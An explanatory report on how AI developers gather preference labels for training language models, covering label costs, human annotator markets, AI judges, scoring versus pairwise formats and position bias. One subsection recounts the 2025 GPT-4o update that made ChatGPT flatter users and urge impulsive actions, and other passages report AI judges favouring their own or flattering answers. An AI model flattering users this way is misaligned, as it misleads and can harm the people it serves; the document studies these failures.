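Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. At these prices, $10,000 buys at most 10,000 human labels or more than a million AI labels. His example of an AI judge is GPT-4o, which is no longer a leading model.

The cost gap was smaller in 2023. Lee and colleagues estimated that it cost 67 cents for a person to read and compare two summaries and 6 cents for GPT-4, including a second GPT-4 run with the order of the summaries swapped. Their estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge.

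GPT-4o's judgments for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, or 4 cents per prompt, with several answers scored for each prompt. One human comparison per prompt would have cost $271,000 at Lambert's minimum price. This difference in cost can determine whether a university group runs the experiment at all, and Lambert argues that cheap labels opened the field to many people who previously could not afford it.

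### What published pipelines use

The table covers the AI-labelled datasets above and two families of open models.

| Pipeline | Who wrote the answers | Who or what judged them | Human labels that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Anthropic's model after the revision stage | A language model applying one of 16 principles | All 135,296 helpfulness comparisons |
| RLAIF, 2023 | Models, in existing datasets from OpenAI and Anthropic | PaLM 2 | None in the AI-labelled training data |
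| UltraFeedback, 2023 | A pool of 17 models | GPT-4 | None in the dataset |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | Strong models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o | None in the pairs |
| Delta learning, 2025 | Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B | No judge: the larger model's answer always wins | None in the pairs |
| Nvidia's Nemotron models | Language models | Annotators and AI judges | Preference data bought through Scale AI |

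"None" refers only to preference labels. People still wrote many of the prompts, chose the scoring criteria and decided which models to use. The models that wrote or judged the answers had often learned from human preferences, so a dataset made without annotators can still reflect human judgments indirectly.

Nvidia is an exception among developers that publish their methods. Lambert reports that it combines human preference data from Scale AI with feedback from language models. Meta also relied on annotators for Llama 3 in 2024. Both companies can afford human labels more easily than a university can, so the absence of annotators from academic recipes may reflect budgets as much as the quality of AI feedback.

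### Mathematics and code

For some tasks, developers no longer need preference labels from humans or AI. The overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats verifiable rewards as a replacement for subjective preferences. For these rewards, a program compares the final answer with a known solution in mathematics, or runs the model's code against tests in coding.

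Comparing an answer with a trusted solution removes the need to judge its correctness unaided, which was a weakness of the early AI judges. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Sometimes it could solve the problem on its own but was misled by the answers it was shown. When it wrote its own solution first and used that as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

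Checking results with a program still requires someone to supply the problem and either a correct solution or good tests, and it doesn't measure whether the explanation is clear. Developers have used rubrics to extend the approach to tasks that lack such a check.

### What is known about closed laboratories

Few facts are documented. Anthropic published the Constitutional AI method, and Lambert writes that the company uses it in its Claude models. This establishes that AI feedback plays a part in training them, but not what share of the preference labels still comes from humans. The figures from 2022 can't be used to determine that share for current models.

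Lambert writes that academic studies find synthetic preference data about as good as human data, yet leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage. He knows open pipelines at first hand from helping develop Tülu 3, but he describes industry practice as more opaque, so accounts of it are largely inference. One hypothesis he mentions is that human data gives developers finer control over a product's behavior, including its personality, though he notes that nobody has studied this. He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as a project grows.

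## Which human judgments do AI developers still pay for?

AI developers still pay for a great deal of human judgment, but the work has changed since 2022. Doctors, lawyers and screenwriters now write and grade tasks from their own fields, and developers also log ordinary users' votes and clicks. Most public figures on this market come from vendors, so they are better evidence of its direction than of its size.

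### Experts by the hour

Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI models, claims to pay an average of $105 an hour, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Generalists, whose duties include looking for errors in AI search output, get $50. One listing offers up to $350 an hour for expertise in psychiatry. AI companies also look for litigators, air traffic controllers and improv actors. A Hollywood screenwriter told CBS News that she spends 30 hours a week checking models' stories for structure, characterization and clunky transitions.

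The psychiatry job includes designing clinical scenarios as well as judging a model's answers to them. A preference label applies to one pair of answers and becomes less useful as the model changes. Developers can reuse a good scenario with a reference solution or a rubric to test every later model, often with an AI judge marking the answers. This probably explains part of the difference in pay.

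Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (August 2026). That is nearly $1.5 billion a year if it pays as much every day. The daily total averages about $133 per contractor, or an hour and a quarter of work at the average rate, so most contractors can't be working full time. The total doesn't separate preference labels from written tasks and other work.

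In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert puts a typical contract for preference data alone at about $500,000, though larger ones vary a lot. The vendor delivers the data in batches, and the buyer discards much of the early ones while the two sides work out what they want. At a dollar or more per label, $500,000 buys at most half a million labels, including the discarded ones. Vendors have limited capacity and favour well-known customers with big budgets, so a small laboratory may struggle to buy good human data even if it can afford one contract.

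### An hour for one comparison

To build *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark that relies on expert judgment, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

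For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's, without being told which was which, and wrote down their reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average, whereas the contractors who compared video clips of robots in 2017 needed three to five seconds.

For each model, the team collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total. If experts made each comparison separately at Mercor's average rate, testing one model would cost over $200,000. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work 47.6% of the time. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because some models had recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

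OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. These are not ordinary percentages. A grader's verdict on the model's work counts as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and for two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same piece of work

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Two graders who picked among the three verdicts at random would average about 56%. Measured from there, the experts are 15 points above chance and the automated grader is 10 points above it, which is a larger gap than "only 5%", as the paper describes it.

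The automated grader agreed less well with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to evidence that models often favour their own answers. The grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading. A grader built on a newer model might do better, but grading is getting harder for experts too. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

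### Votes from users

Arena (first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) gets its judgments for free. Visitors to its website enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The company publishes a leaderboard and sells developers more detailed evaluations of their models. Sacra's investor research report *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* contrasts Arena's five million unpaid evaluators with the doctors, lawyers and PhDs Mercor supplies to AI labs for an estimated $60 to $200 an hour.

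Arena launched its first paid product in September 2025. In its press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, the company claims that annualized revenue passed $30 million that December and lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among its customers. By June 2026 the figure was $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Annualized revenue projects revenue from a short recent period over a full year, and Arena's chief executive acknowledges that customers pay by use rather than by subscription, so a few large tests before a model launch could temporarily raise the figure. Sacra estimates that a competitor, Design Arena, which sells private evaluations and preference data to laboratories, reached $60 million in annualized revenue in July 2026.

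This is good evidence that developers will pay to learn which model people prefer, but weaker evidence that they need people to label training data. A developer can train a model entirely on AI feedback and still pay to have people test the finished model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows what can go wrong when users do the judging. The company finished releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and started withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

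OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation of how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

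OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 10%, the candid answer scores 0.6 points higher overall (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3). At 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, so changing the weight alone reverses which answer training favors.

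OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

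The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on that feedback makes the model more flattering, and the same bias then makes the model look better in the A/B test.

How much of the problem came from the thumbs data is still uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. The company nonetheless promised to give more weight to hands-on testing by a few experienced people, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests on many more users look good.

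### Google's raters

Google has used contractors to review and edit the answers of its Gemini chatbot. In September 2025, Wired reported that over 200 of them, who were employed or managed by the outsourcing company GlobalLogic, had lost their jobs. According to Deccan Herald's summary of the Wired article, they checked whether the answers were accurate and sounded natural.

The workers feared that they were being "set up to replace themselves". Business Standard (2025) reports that internal documents seen by Wired suggested GlobalLogic was using the workers to train a Google AI system that could take over the rating. Andrew Lauzon, a rater who joined in 2024, received his termination email on 15 August. When he asked why, the company told him that the project was ramping down.

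Many of the workers blamed a dispute over pay and conditions instead. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that "super raters", a better-paid group, earned $28 to $32 an hour if GlobalLogic hired them directly and $18 to $22 if a subcontractor did. In February, Fortune (2025) had covered a complaint alleging that the company illegally silenced workers who discussed pay. A super rater team leader said that after he circulated a union survey, managers deleted posts about working conditions and introduced a new policy for internal social channels.

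The documents are evidence of a plan to automate the work, but they don't show that an AI rater had replaced anyone by then. Employees also alleged that GlobalLogic kept hiring while it cut existing staff. If so, lower-paid workers replaced at least some of the dismissed raters.

### A competitive asset or a shrinking remnant

Human preference data may still give developers an advantage. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep hiring specialists to annotate data even though they have the strongest models. This spending would make little sense if AI labels were just as good. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 provide more direct evidence. They mention data workers whose tasks include choosing preferred outputs for training, so Anthropic was still buying human preferences for models it released in 2025.

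These purchases may instead be what remains of a practice that developers are gradually giving up. Meta wrote in its Llama 3 report that models had generated most of its training data. Automatic checks have replaced human judgment in much of the training for mathematics and code, and the Google documents suggest that ordinary rating may be automated too. Lambert thinks that synthetic data dominates wherever models are more reliable than people, but he sees a lasting role for humans at the limits of what models can do and in establishing which answers are correct.

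The two readings are compatible if they refer to different quantities. Suppose a developer spent $10 million of its $12 million human data budget on human comparisons in 2022, and now spends the same $10 million out of $100 million. Comparisons have fallen from 83% of the budget to 10%, but the developer buys as many as before and may depend on them just as much. The public evidence fits this fairly well, because the visible growth is in expert work and evaluation. But no leading developer has published the figures that would confirm it.

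### What developers stopped disclosing

In *Decoding Alignment*, Ilias Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. He asked ten questions of each, including how the developer hired and trained its annotators and how much preference data it collected, and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information). Only the early GPT, Claude and Llama documents contained high-quality information, and later ones contained much less or none.

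For InstructGPT, OpenAI reported how many annotators it used, their ages, their education and where they came from. Chalkidis found no further information about annotators in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models. In 2023, Meta described the tests it used to screen annotators for Llama 2, but the Llama 4 model card mentions only "human-generated data from our vendors". In its documents for Gemma, Google says little more than that it collected preference pairs from human raters.

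Chalkidis suggests several possible reasons why developers stopped describing their annotators: greater use of AI feedback, commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and a lack of anything new to report. Developers might say little because human preference data is still valuable or because it is now a minor part of their work, so their silence doesn't support one explanation over the other. Chalkidis also worries that it hides the people who do the work, many of them in poorer countries according to press reports.

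Outsiders can't examine the data either. Of the six families, only Claude has a public preference dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022. According to Lambert, vendor contracts often forbid the buyer from releasing some of the data, and labs normally keep the workers' instructions private. CBS News found that workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements and that job postings usually leave out the developer's name.

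*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where a narrow or undisclosed choice of respondents can bias the result. Users of a current model can't find out whose preferences it learned or whether the annotators followed the developer's published rules.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

The main exception to the lack of open human data is HelpSteer3-Preference, which Nvidia released in March 2025 for anyone to use, including commercially. It contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 models wrote the answers. Two companies supplied the annotators:

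| Part of the dataset | Comparisons | Supplier | Extra requirement | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | None | 0.896 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | Scale AI | Relevant degree | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency | 0.857 |

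Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers. They chose one of six options, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or marked that neither answer was valid. They also wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. They could search the internet but not use a language model, a rule meant to keep AI judgments out of the human labels.

The kappa values are much higher than the roughly 0.45 for the InstructGPT annotators, but most of the difference may come from how Wang and colleagues processed the labels. For each pair of answers, they kept only the three judgments that agreed most with each other, and they dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Suppose five people give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The team keeps the first three and records a clear preference for the first answer, although two of the five people preferred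 the second. Agreement is bound to be high after this filtering. Weighted kappa also gives little weight to small differences, so these values aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

The labels also differ by supplier. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's gave more hedged judgments that averaged close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company may have trained its workers to be more or less decisive, perhaps unintentionally, but the prompts given to Translated may also have been easier.

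Reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model picks the better answer. Both scores were roughly ten points above those of the best earlier reward models. The earlier models had learned from different prompts and answers as well as different labels, so the improvement doesn't show that human labels are better than AI ones. A researcher could test this by having a current AI judge label the same pairs and training a second reward model on those labels. Outside researchers can run this experiment on HelpSteer3-Preference, but not on the data behind the AI laboratories' leading models.

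## Should a rater compare two answers or score each alone?

Annotators compared answers in pairs for HelpSteer3-Preference, while GPT-4 scored every answer in UltraFeedback. Either kind of label can train a reward model, but the two formats often lead to different judgments of the same answers. Which format works better depends on how the developer will use those judgments.

Suppose a perfectly careful reader would give answer A 6.3 points out of 7 and answer B 5.9. The main formats would record this small difference in different ways:

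| Format | What the rater does | Likely record |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two answers, with no tie allowed | A |
| Choice with ties | Picks one answer or calls them equal | A, or a tie |
| Graded preference | Marks how much better one answer is | A is slightly better |
| Score on a scale | Gives each answer a whole number without seeing the other | 6 and 6 |
| Ranking of many | Puts several answers in order | A, then B, then the rest |

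If two answers differ slightly in quality but both round to 6, scoring each alone loses the difference. A forced choice records which answer is better but not by how much, so a pair worth 7 and 1 would leave the same record.

### When people use both formats

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) measured how often scores and comparisons contradict each other. A small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-3.5 did the same on a larger scale. The team then converted the scores into preferences, so if one answer scored 5 and the other 4, the first was preferred, and if both scored 5, they tied.

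| Scores against direct comparison | Annotators (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Scores tie, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Scores pick a winner, comparison ties | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper's main finding is that the two formats disagree on about 60% of pairs. Most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format. Outright reversals are much rarer, but still common enough to worry about. When the annotators' scores and comparisons both produced a winner, it was the same answer only about two-thirds of the time.

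The format may not be the main cause, because people also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. By the same count, the annotators' scores and comparisons agree on 63.1% of pairs. Changing the format therefore seems to cause about as much disagreement as changing the annotator, so the 60% may partly reflect inconsistency in labelling generally.

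The pairs for which comparing and scoring gave contradictory results tended to be close in quality, so the preference could depend on which qualities raters gave more weight. In one example, the annotators who compared two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull. Those who scored the answers separately marked the dense one down, partly because it didn't follow the instructions.

The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. Alpaca's win rate rose by 11.2 points with the comparison-trained reward model and by 5.3 with the score-trained one. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained model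 and 5 with the score-trained one. The test had only 553 instructions, so a gap of 0.7 points means little, and it is safer to conclude that comparison data lost its advantage under scoring than that it did worse.

### Two reward models from the same answers

Those reward models learned from an AI judge's labels. For human labels, the closest test is *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia's predecessor to HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators first scored two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then compared them on the same six-step scale as in HelpSteer3-Preference. The scale has no option for a tie, because the team wanted to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look closely at small differences.

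The two formats agreed well here, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the stated preference. The same people gave both judgments one after the other, so their scores probably influenced their comparisons. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. This is good evidence that people notice differences too small for a five-point scale to record.

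Banning ties didn't eliminate them, because the team averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair, and two slight votes for A and one for B average close to zero. About 22% of pairs were near-ties of this kind, and the team left them out of training. In all, filtering raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, which suggests how much similar processing may have added to the agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference.

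Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The results depended on how the training used the strength of each preference:

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
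| Comparisons, with Meta's margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with the loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

In the fourth row, a pair rated "much better" gets three times the weight of one rated "slightly better". With that change, comparisons caught up with scores, and the 0.3-point gap is too small to favour either. The last row suggests that each format held some information the other lacked. Asking the same annotators for both seems sensible for a developer who can afford it.

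### Why comparisons can measure better

When raters score each answer alone, one rater's 5 may be another's 6, and the same person may become stricter over several weeks. In a comparison, that strictness applies to both answers and cancels out. A rater's view of what makes an answer better can still change, which is why the OpenAI summarization team kept repeating certain comparisons. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar et al., 2025) cites several studies in which people ranked texts more reliably by comparing them than by rating them directly.

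AI judges have a different problem with scales, because their scores can cluster on a few numbers. When Licht and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to score the negativity of political adverts from 1 to 9, it gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. Scores derived from human comparisons were spread much more evenly. Across their three datasets, having AI judges compare texts gave better measurements than asking them to score each one alone.

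But the raw score leaves out the probabilities that the judge, a language model, assigned to each possible score before answering. A developer can use these to calculate a weighted average. If a judge puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 7, the weighted score is 6.4 instead of 6. In the study, these weighted scores were at least as good as comparisons. The method needs access to the probabilities, which some closed models don't provide, and it helps less when the judge is almost certain of one score, as the larger Llama model often was.

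Comparing every pair of texts also takes more judgments than scoring each text alone. For 100 texts, it takes 4,950 judgments rather than 100. Researchers usually compare only a sample of the pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to the results.

### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

The strongest evidence for scoring each answer alone comes from a test of what distracts AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to be more assertive, long-winded or flattering, and told it not to change any facts or figures, even wrong ones. The judges were a small and a large model from each of two families, Llama and Qwen2.5.

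One dataset, built from the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, had 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as "exactly three paragraphs". The judges had instructions to assess only the formatting and ignore length. They received two answers that both followed every rule, one with an added distraction, so the correct verdict was a tie.

The other dataset was MT-Bench, whose open-ended questions have no such check. The team recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer, and counted how often the rewritten version won.

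| Judge | Flips on MT-Bench, comparing | Flips on MT-Bench, scoring | Ties on equal answers, comparing | Ties on equal answers, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and scores flipped in 9%. The three distractions had about the same effect, and the large judges were no harder to distract than the small ones. When the judges compared equally good answers, they almost never called a tie, although the prompt allowed ties.

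A leaderboard built on comparisons has the same problem. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six models in MT-Bench, made the answers of the bottom three more assertive, and ranked them again. Those three models climbed sharply when answers were compared but moved much less when each answer was scored alone.

The 35% measures how easily the verdict changes, not how often it becomes wrong, because the team compared each new verdict with the judge's earlier one. On an open-ended question, some readers might prefer the more confident version. The judges date from 2024. The team left out GPT models, partly because they had written or edited the test answers. Nobody seems to have published a replication with judges from 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

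### Do tied scores hide the flips?

A low flip rate could come from a coarse scale, since a judge that gives nearly every answer a 6 will rarely change its verdict. The two answers from the start of this section were worth 6.3 and 5.9. If a confident tone adds half a point to the second, it rises to 6.4 and a comparison flips. Whole-number scores stay at 6 and 6, so they don't show the effect of the tone.

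Tripathi and colleagues used probability-weighted scores, which should preserve small differences. Such averages almost never match exactly, so tie rates of 85% to 93% suggest that the scores were rounded at some stage. Some of the gap between 35% and 9% may therefore come from the coarser scale.

Another of their experiments suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They paired an answer that obeyed all the formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, then made the faulty answer more assertive. A tie counted as a mistake because one answer was better. Judges comparing the two answers picked the correct one much less often after this change, especially if the faulty one broke only one or two rules, while judges scoring each answer alone did about as well as before. At least for rules that a program can check, the scoring judges paid more attention to whether the answers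 followed them.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for cases where one answer decisively wins a comparison even though the two answers get nearly equal scores when rated alone. Which result is more accurate depends on the case. In the formatting test, the nearly equal scores were correct, but the annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference often had a real preference that their scores didn't show.

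In training data, a tie does less harm than a flipped comparison. A tie produces no preference pair, so the model learns nothing from it, while a flipped comparison teaches the model that the confident wrong answer is better. But a judge that ties on most answers is of little use for ranking two nearly equal models.

### Position bias and swapping the order

Comparison has another weakness that scoring one answer at a time avoids: somebody has to put one of the answers first. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands. Let d be the judge's real preference for the first answer over the second, measured as a gap in Bradley-Terry scores, and let b be the extra pull of first place. Then

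P(first answer chosen) = s(d + b), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Suppose the judge slightly prefers A, with d = 0.5, and being shown first adds b = 1 to an answer's advantage. With A first, the judge chooses A with probability s(1.5), or 82%, where s is the logistic function. With B first, B's advantage is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the judge chooses B with probability s(0.5), or 62%, and A with probability 38%. The judge therefore seems to favour A strongly when A is first, and B when B is first.

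The remedy is to ask the rater twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Measured in A's favor, the two gaps are d + b and d − b, which average to d, so the bias cancels. Here the average of 1.5 and −0.5 is 0.5, which gives A a corrected probability of 62%. Averaging the two percentages directly, as Lee and colleagues did for their AI labels, gives 60%, which is slightly too close to an even split.

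Many developers see only the verdict, not the probability. If this judge always names the likelier winner, it picks A when A is first and B when B is first, and the usual rule is to call that a tie. The same happens whenever the bias is larger than the real preference. With b = 1, the judge can settle only pairs where, without the bias, it would favour one answer at least 73% of the time. Swapping the order prevents a biased verdict, but it can't recover the small differences that the comparison was meant to detect.

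Presenting each pair in both orders removes only errors that depend on position. A rater's bias toward a confident tone, for example, remains when the order changes. Tripathi and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, and a third of the verdicts still flipped.

People seem to have much less position bias than AI judges. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Even this 5.1-point gap may not be bias, because the second answer also got the higher helpfulness score more often, by a similar margin. The second answer may have come from a stronger model more often. Wang and colleagues contrast the gap with position biases of 25% to 75% reported for GPT-4 and Claude in 2023.

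### Do newer judges still need the swap?

Most AI judges favor an answer partly because of its position, and the exceptions are hard to predict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026, showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Within Google's previous generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 points and the cheaper Flash version by 12.5.

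Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found two judges that nearly always repeated their verdicts under those conditions, yet had a position bias of more than 10 points.

A good result on one task doesn't carry over to another either. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by just 4.1 points on MT-Bench. When it compared summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports, the order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent pairs and favored the second summary much less strongly. Long answers can be harder still. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that 78.7% of verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, were contradictory on one dataset.

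The direction of the order effect can also change with the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had AI judges decide which of two school texts was easier to understand and which of two student essays was better. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict depended on the order, it favoured the first text 97% of the time for the school texts and 3% of the time for the essays. A developer therefore can't measure b once and apply the same correction to every task.

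They mainly argue that flips matter less than they seem to. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 96% of the school-text pairs that teachers had ranked furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest ones. Getting a close pair wrong hardly changes a ranking. Gemma-3-4B, a small judge, gave the same verdict in both orders on 22% of these pairs, yet its overall ranking matched the teachers' about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%. Across all the judges and both datasets, consistency on the far-apart pairs predicted ranking quality well, but overall consistency did not predict it reliably.

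This is a reason not to reject a judge just because it flips often, but it doesn't justify dropping the swap, since Brocai and Becker used both orders and treated a flip as a tie. Their argument applies better to rankings than to training data, because training pairs are often close and each wrong label goes into training.

Judging each pair in both orders remains standard in careful work. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge does this, and a win counts only if the two verdicts match. Judging each pair once, in random order, takes half as many judgments and turns position bias into noise. That is enough for an average over thousands of pairs, but it doesn't correct any single label.

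A judge that scores each answer alone can still show position bias. The prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each, and the judge picks one. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated such lists so that every score appeared equally often in every position. On a set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last of five options 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, where an unbiased judge would pick each about 20%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option instead, and the larger GPT-OSS model was nearly even. Averaging scores over random orders helped some judges, and for those, about three orders gave most of the possible improvement.

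### Preferences that go in circles

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that preferences are transitive, but AI judges' preferences sometimes aren't. Tripathi and colleagues tested two Llama 3 judges on UltraFeedback answers and found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Truly circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, may be rare. Brocai and Becker found practically none with any of their six judges after combining results from both orders of presenting the answers. Nearly all the violations they saw involved ties, where the judge couldn't separate A from B or B from C but could separate A from C. This isn't necessarily irrational, because someone who can't feel a five-gram difference between two parcels may still feel a ten-gram one.

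Another problem with ranking many answers at once is that the order of any two can depend on what else is in the list, which can't happen when each answer is scored alone. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced one answer in a set of three, the order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and the replacement's position.

### Training a scoring judge on pairs

Developers can also train a judge on comparisons and then have it score answers one at a time. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model gives each answer one of two scores, depending on whether it meets a criterion such as containing no invented facts.

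They start from the premise that a small judge model learns a criterion poorly from separate labelled answers. If one answer passes and an answer to a different question fails, the two answers also differ in subject, length and style, and the judge may learn any of these differences instead of the criterion. So for each labelled answer, a larger model writes a close variant that should get the opposite verdict. A third model checks the pair in both orders and rejects it if either verdict is wrong. The small judge trains on both the single answers and the pairs, but in use it scores one answer at a time.

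Averaged over six criteria, the judge scored 90.4 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and failures equal weight. Training on single answers alone gave 87.9, and training on pairs alone gave 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5. The pairs were therefore useful only as a supplement to single answers. The judge also beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 78.6. But Gemini, the larger model, had no training on these criteria, so that result is better evidence of the value of specialising than of the value of the format.

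How well training a judge on both formats together works probably depends on how the pairs are made. Earlier work on the judge Prometheus 2 found that joint training did worse than training two judges separately and averaging their weights. Zangooei and colleagues found the opposite, which they attribute to building each pair from an answer already in the scoring data instead of using an unrelated set of comparisons.

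### Which format for which purpose?

Scores suit any decision that needs a fixed threshold. A developer choosing which answers a model should imitate may want only those rated at least 4 out of 5, and a comparison doesn't show whether the better of two answers is good enough. The same applies to reward models. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the model trained on scores gave numbers close to the annotators' scale, while the best comparison-trained model's numbers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and could be interpreted only relative to those for other answers to the same prompt.

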